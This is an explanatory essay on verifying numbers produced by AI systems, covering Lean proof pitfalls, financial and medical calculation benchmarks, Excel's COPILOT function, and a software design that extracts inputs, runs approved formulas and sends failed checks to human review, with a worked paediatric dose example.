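OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts on October 6, 2026, and withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of these three did, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog about Lean.

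A complete Lean proof would have exposed the sign error, because the faulty step would not have followed from the ones before it. But the withdrawals alone are weak evidence for this, because more than half of the manuscripts had no code and all three withdrawals came from one mistake.

Lean can't determine whether the statement it has checked is the one the author meant. Xena gives an example with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A short Lean version that looks right is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a properly written statement but would reject any proof of it.

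A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily have thought it did.

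Comparing the statement with the intended claim can take a lot of work. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics. An AI system wrote the roughly 5,600 lines of definitions that determine what the theorem's statement means. Xena's author had not met anyone who had carefully checked the part that defines the most unusual groups.

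Someone also has to run the checker, which can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked the blog's author to examine its 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem, an ordinary computer ran out of memory, and the company had to provide a machine with 96 processor cores. The checker can also have faults. Lean's developers reported one in the kernel in August 2026, so important proofs are worth checking with separately written software as well.

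For a numerical answer, a formal statement that does not match the intended problem is a set-up error. Lean could prove that a loan of $240,000 at 0.5 percent a month requires 360 payments of $1,438.92, to the nearest cent, but not that the lender charges 0.5 percent a month.

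## How should a deployed system produce and check numbers?

Few users will cast out nines or look up a tax rule, so most checking has to happen in the system around the model, such as a bank's chatbot, a hospital's dose calculator or a spreadsheet assistant. Recent tests in finance and medicine suggest that developers should worry about where the inputs and formulas come from at least as much as about the arithmetic.

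### The 57 percent figure

In September 2026, headlines such as Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026) reported that chatbots get most financial questions wrong. The figure comes from *Artificial Authority* (2026), a study by Saturn, a British company that sells AI software to financial advisers. Saturn has a commercial interest in showing that general chatbots aren't good enough, although this doesn't make its results wrong.

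Saturn asked 18 models 121 questions about subjects such as pensions, tax and debt, and ran each question five times. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports that the 17 models still in use passed 43 percent of the time on average, and that the best, Claude Opus 5, passed 61 percent. On hard questions, which combined several tax rules and required exact figures, the average was 12 percent.

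An answer passed only if it included every figure, rule, warning and deadline that Saturn required. A reply with the right total but no deadline would fail, so the study doesn't show that 57 percent of the numbers were wrong. Randall reports the shares of four kinds of failure, which together leave more than a third of the failures unexplained.

| Kind of failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Incomplete in a way that no other category covers | 37.1% |
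| Required figure, limit or deadline missing | 18.4% |
| Invented rule | 6.1% |
| Out-of-date rule | 2.3% |
| Not reported | 36.1% |

If each failure belongs to only one category, arithmetic mistakes account for at most the remaining 36.1 percent of failures, or about 21 percent of all answers. The models also failed 46 percent of the easiest questions, which required no calculation. A calculator would therefore have prevented only a minority of the failures.

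The Chinese financial news site 金融界, in *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), describes two of the more serious errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 misinterpreted a pension rule, which could have cost the user £17,500 in tax. In a question about student loans, a model invented a rule that borrowers can stop repaying when they move abroad. Any calculation based on these rules would contain a set-up error, even if the arithmetic were correct.

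Chatbots also make plain calculation errors on financial questions. In an earlier test described in Futurism's *Accounting Error*, Grok added a monthly rent of $3,700 to utilities of $200 and got $4,900 instead of $3,900. The hundreds digits add up to 9, so a close carry error would produce exactly this answer, although a single answer can't show what caused the mistake.

Chatbots can also do better when judged by a different standard. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* (2026) describes research in which following a chatbot's advice would have left people with more savings overall, though the advice was weaker in complicated situations, such as losing a job.

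### What medical calculators reveal

Medical calculation benchmarks make it easier to separate the causes of errors, because the inputs and formulas are known. In *MedCalc-Bench* (2024), a model reads a patient's notes and calculates a value that doctors use, such as estimated kidney function. The benchmark covers 55 medical calculators, and a decimal answer counts as correct if it is within 5 percent of the answer key. On a revised version, the best models on one public leaderboard scored 34.8 percent when given just the notes and the question.

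Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, added the formula to the prompt, with definitions and units for its inputs. This raised the accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, from 51.9 to 81.5 percent. On a smaller sample, accuracy rose from 36.0 to 85.5 percent for its successor, GLM-4.7. GPT-5.2 with search and tools solved 140 of the 198 problems that GLM-4.6V got wrong with its best prompt.

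From these results, Krohn-Grimberghe estimates that errors in recalling the formula lowered the models' scores by about 30 percentage points, arithmetic errors by 5 to 13 points, and errors in reading the notes by 3 to 5 points. The split is rough because it compares different models and because both GLM models could run code without being told to. Formula errors, the largest loss, are also the easiest to prevent, because models, like doctors, don't need to know these formulas by heart.

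Errors in reading the notes are rarer but harder to detect. One patient, a 51-year-old man weighing 49 kilograms, had a creatinine level of 1.0 mg/dL at an outpatient visit and 2.0 at an emergency admission six days later. Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood. A common formula estimates how many millilitres of blood they clear of it per minute:

(140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine).

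The answer key used the emergency value, which gives 89 × 49 / (72 × 2.0) = 30.3. GLM-4.7 used the value from the outpatient visit, which doubles the result to 60.6. Both values are measurements of the same patient in the same unit, and both results are plausible, so neither a unit check nor a size estimate would catch the mistake.

The answer key contained similar mistakes. Its makers had used GPT-4 to extract the inputs and ordinary scripts to do the calculations. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues estimate in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) that at least 27 percent of the 1,047 test answers in the original release were wrong or impossible to calculate from the notes.

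One question asked for a patient's anion gap, a measure of the acid balance in the blood, corrected for the protein albumin. The notes didn't give an albumin level, and GPT-4 seems to have used the haemoglobin level of 17.1 g/dL instead. The script then calculated

(136 − 101 − 5) + 2.5 × (4 − 17.1) = −2.75.

The arithmetic is correct, but nobody can have an albumin level of 17.1. A limit on that input would have stopped the calculation, and the right response was that the notes didn't contain enough information.

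These mistakes made good models look worse. With web search and code, four frontier models scored between 62.5 and 69.4 percent against the original answer key, and 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the corrected one. The mistakes also affected training. Ye and colleagues trained one copy of a small model on the original answers and another on recomputed answers. On cases that physicians had worked out themselves, the first copy scored 38.4 percent and the second scored 51.9 percent.

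The scripts also had faults. Krohn-Grimberghe found more than 20 in the revised version, including a misspelling of "disease" that gave patients no points for liver disease. Another script used 548.66 instead of 584.66 for the molecular weight of bilirubin. Code doesn't drop carries, but it repeats a faulty formula for every patient, so a developer has to test the formulas too.

### Advice from spreadsheet makers

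A spreadsheet already contains a reliable calculator, so there is little reason to have a language model do the sums. Microsoft tried out an Excel function called COPILOT, which sent a prompt and any selected cells to a model and put the reply in a cell. Microsoft advised against using it for numerical calculations and recommended ordinary formulas such as SUM for anything that must be accurate or reproducible. It also warned that the same inputs could give different results as the model changed.

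Office Watch's *Excel's Copilot() Function Can Be Dangerous in the Wrong Hands* reports that the formula =COPILOT("sum the numbers above") returned 15, and that adding the word "all" produced a very different answer. The function had access only to cells named in the formula, and this formula named none. The model therefore had no numbers to add, but it gave an answer where a person would have asked which numbers to use.

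Microsoft set September 14, 2026 as the date for withdrawing Excel's =COPILOT function, which had never left preview (*Frontier =COPILOT function in Excel will no longer be available*, 2026). Microsoft gave no technical reason, so the withdrawal isn't evidence about the function's arithmetic. Users can still ask Copilot, the assistant in Excel's side panel, to write a formula.

In a spreadsheet, it is usually better to have the model write a formula than supply a number. As Office Watch's *Microsoft Drops Excel COPILOT()* (2026) points out, a formula stays in the workbook, recalculates when its inputs change, and is visible to anyone who opens the file. A number copied from a chat has none of these advantages.

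Google Sheets has a similar AI function, but its replies are limited to text. Google notes that the version history attributes an inserted reply to the user who inserted it, so someone tracing a wrong figure would find a colleague's name and not the model's. If the prompt combines text from separate cells, Sheets shows no reminder to refresh the reply when those cells change, so an outdated value can stay in place.

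Microsoft's *What is Copilot in Excel?* tells users to verify whatever the assistant creates and to avoid using it for financial, legal or medical decisions. A developer can have software do much of that verification instead.

### A seven-step design

The sequence below uses the model for work that requires language and ordinary software for nearly everything else.

1. The model finds each input and returns its value, unit and date, along with the exact passage it came from. It leaves the field empty if the input is missing.
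2. The model proposes a formula, preferably from a list that experts have approved.
3. The software runs the formula in code, without leaving the model to choose whether to use the tool.
4. The software checks the inputs, units and result.
5. The software inserts the result into the reply, so the model never retypes it.
6. The software saves a record of all these steps.
7. If an input is missing or a check fails, the software withholds the number and sends the case to a person.

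The first step deserves the most testing. In a benchmark from the University of St.Gallen with 2,878 questions about 480 annual reports, language models were good at interpreting information but poor at finding it. If the model has to quote the exact passage, the software can catch invented numbers by checking that the passage appears in the document and contains the number. In the albumin case, the passage would have read "hemoglobin 17.1 g/dL", and searching it for "albumin" would have found nothing.

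The creatinine case needs a different safeguard, because both passages are in the notes and both mention creatinine. The software could collect every creatinine value in the notes and ask a person to choose when they differ by more than a set amount. Better instructions may not be enough. Krohn-Grimberghe told the models to build a timeline, identify the right visit and justify their choice between conflicting values. This fixed this patient's result, but overall accuracy rose by only 0.5 percentage points in GLM-4.6V and fell by 1.5 points in GLM-4.7.

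In the second step, each approved formula should be stored with a version number, the required units and the conditions for using it. Ye and colleagues found a question that applied a correction for high blood sugar to a patient whose blood sugar was dangerously low. A stored condition would have blocked this. For tax rules, the conditions should include the dates when the rule is valid, so that the software rejects last year's allowance. The software would also reject an invented rule, because it wouldn't be on the approved list.

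Someone has to keep this list up to date, and it will never cover every question. When the model proposes a new formula, the software can test it on cases with known answers. A person should then compare the formula with the question before the system uses it.

Having software insert the result into the text prevents most reporting errors. Ni mentions financial summaries with serious misstatements caused by copying or combining figures incorrectly. The model can write a sentence with a placeholder, such as "The dose is [DOSE]", which the software replaces with the stored result. The stored result should include the unit, because otherwise the model could write "mL" after a number of milligrams. The software should also reject replies containing any other number that isn't in the record.

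For each answer, the system should record the question, the inputs and the passages they came from, the formula, the code, the result and the outcome of each check. It should also record the model and prompt versions and anyone who approved the answer. Another person can then rerun the calculation without relying on the model's explanation.

### A dose as an example

The following figures are only an illustration and not medical advice. Suppose a child weighs 18 kilograms, the prescribed dose is 15 milligrams per kilogram, and the medicine contains 120 milligrams in 5 millilitres. The dose is

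15 mg/kg × 18 kg = 270 mg,

and since each millilitre contains 120 / 5 = 24 milligrams, the volume is

270 mg / (24 mg/mL) = 11.25 mL.

Now suppose the notes give the weight as 40 pounds, about 18.1 kilograms, and the model extracts it as 40 kilograms. The software calculates a dose of 600 milligrams, or 25 millilitres, more than twice the right amount. The arithmetic is correct, and the units cancel because the weight is mislabelled as kilograms. Checking that the dose is 15 milligrams per kilogram doesn't catch the error either, because 600 / 40 is 15.

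To catch this error, the system has to compare the weight with information from elsewhere:

- The passage in the notes says "40 lb" and the extracted value says "40 kg". Comparing the two units stops the calculation.
- If the notes say only "40", the passage contains no unit, and the software should treat the weight as missing.
- If someone wrote "40 kg" in the notes by mistake, the passage and the extracted value agree. A limit based on age can still expose the error. For a five-year-old, the software might accept weights from 12 to 30 kilograms without asking (an invented range, which a real system would have to base on growth data).

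A limit on the dose alone may be too loose. An adult maximum of 1,000 milligrams, for example, would allow 600 milligrams for a small child. The age-based limit also misses smaller errors. A weight of 28 kilograms instead of 18 falls within the range and gives a dose of 420 milligrams. Comparing the weight with the child's last recorded weight would probably catch this error.

Another risk is that the medicine's strength differs from the one used in the calculation. If the bottle contains 250 milligrams in 5 millilitres, 11.25 millilitres contain 562.5 milligrams, almost as much as in the weight error. The patient's notes would not show this. Whoever gives the medicine has to compare the strength on the label with the one used in the calculation, so the reply should state the strength it used next to the volume.

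### Assumptions to replace

Many ways of checking a colleague's work rely on assumptions about people. A developer who applies those assumptions to a model may leave out necessary checks. The table gives a design rule to replace each assumption.

| Assumption based on people | Design rule |
|---|---|
| A fluent answer shows care. | Ignore the tone of an answer when deciding what to check. |
| An explanation is an audit trail. | Keep the software's own record of inputs, code and results. |
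| A correct sample covers similar cases. | Test a random sample of real work, and test new kinds of task separately. |
| A model update changes nothing. | Fix the model version, and repeat the tests before switching. |
| Someone who lacks a number will ask for it. | Don't calculate until every required input has a source. |
| A second opinion is independent. | Include at least one check that doesn't use a model. |

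Fluency is a poor sign that an answer is correct, since wrong answers in Saturn's study sounded as authoritative as correct ones. The second and third rules follow from Haiku's mistaken account of carrying the 1 and GPT-5.2's unexpected failure on 127 × 82.

A change of model is easy to miss. Copilot in Excel can use models from either Anthropic or OpenAI, and its "Auto" setting chooses between them. A manual choice lasts only until Excel closes. Two people, or the same person on two days, could therefore get their formulas from different models. Models can differ greatly, as the two versions of Claude Sonnet did in Panda's tests. Changing a prompt, tool or formula can also affect the results, so the developer should repeat the tests after those changes too.

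A useful test set includes a fresh random sample of the system's work and every case it has gotten wrong before, to show whether a known fault has returned. The answer key also needs checking, because errors like those in the original MedCalc-Bench could lead a developer to reject the better of two models.

Ye and colleagues also show that agreement between repeated model runs doesn't guarantee a correct answer. They recomputed the answers with five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro and normally accepted a result if at least four agreed. Physicians then worked out 50 of the cases in which this result differed most from the original key. They agreed with the new answer in 37 cases and with the old one in 10, so the new answer was wrong in about a quarter of these unusually difficult cases.

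### Matching the checks to the cost of an error

Software checks cost almost nothing, so a system can run them on every number. A person's time is expensive, and the developer has to choose where to spend it. If the main risk is losing money, reviewing a number is worthwhile when

e × d × L > k,

where e is the chance that the number is wrong after the software checks, d the share of errors that a reviewer catches, L the loss from an error that gets through, and k the cost of the review.

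Suppose one number in 1,000 is wrong and reviewers catch 80 percent of errors. If a mistake would cost £17,500, like the one about the pension rule, a review is worth up to 0.001 × 0.8 × £17,500 = £14, enough to pay for several minutes of a reviewer's time. For a £5 mistake in a household budget, a review is worth less than half a penny. The user can also correct the budget later, whereas 金融界 notes that a single pension or tax mistake may be impossible to undo.

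The formula is less suitable for medicine, because it requires putting a price on harm to a patient. A hospital could instead require a person to approve every dose, or at least every dose of the more dangerous drugs, even if the system rarely fails.

False alarms take up much of a reviewer's time. If a system makes 2,000 calculations a day and its checks wrongly stop 4 percent of them, someone has to review 80 correct results, which takes four hours at three minutes each. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1 percent cuts the work to one hour. It probably also improves the review, since someone who sees almost nothing but false alarms may start approving cases without reading them.

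Ye and colleagues regard physicians' time as the main limit on this kind of work. Their recomputation disagreed with 286 of the 1,047 original answers, and the copies did not agree on an answer in another 160 cases. Physicians could work through only 50 of the disputed cases, with one physician per case, so even a good method of selecting cases can leave more than people can check.

A system can reduce people's workload by sending them only the cases that need them. Ye and colleagues recommend that a model refer unusual cases to a person but rarely decline ordinary ones. Declining was correct in 7.4 percent of the test cases with an agreed result, because the notes didn't allow an answer. A system that always produces a number would get all of these cases wrong, but declining too often would leave people with as much work as before.

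In most of the 50 cases, the physicians saw only the notes and the question, so that the existing answers couldn't influence them. A hospital could do the same for high-risk doses by having a pharmacist work out the dose from the notes before the software shows its own. This takes longer than approving a number, but a pharmacist who sees 600 milligrams next to a correct multiplication may never go back to the notes and see "lb". For routine cases, it may be enough to show which check failed and the passage the input came from.

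Ordinary review seems to let many errors through. Randall (2026) reports in *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* that more than six in ten financial professionals surveyed believed an AI-generated error had reached clients. The survey measured beliefs rather than confirmed errors, and it came from Macabacus, which sells software to finance teams.

A developer can estimate d, the share of errors that reviewers catch, by mixing cases with known errors into the reviewers' work and removing those cases before anyone uses the results. A small trial gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted errors, the true share could be anywhere from about 56 to 94 percent.
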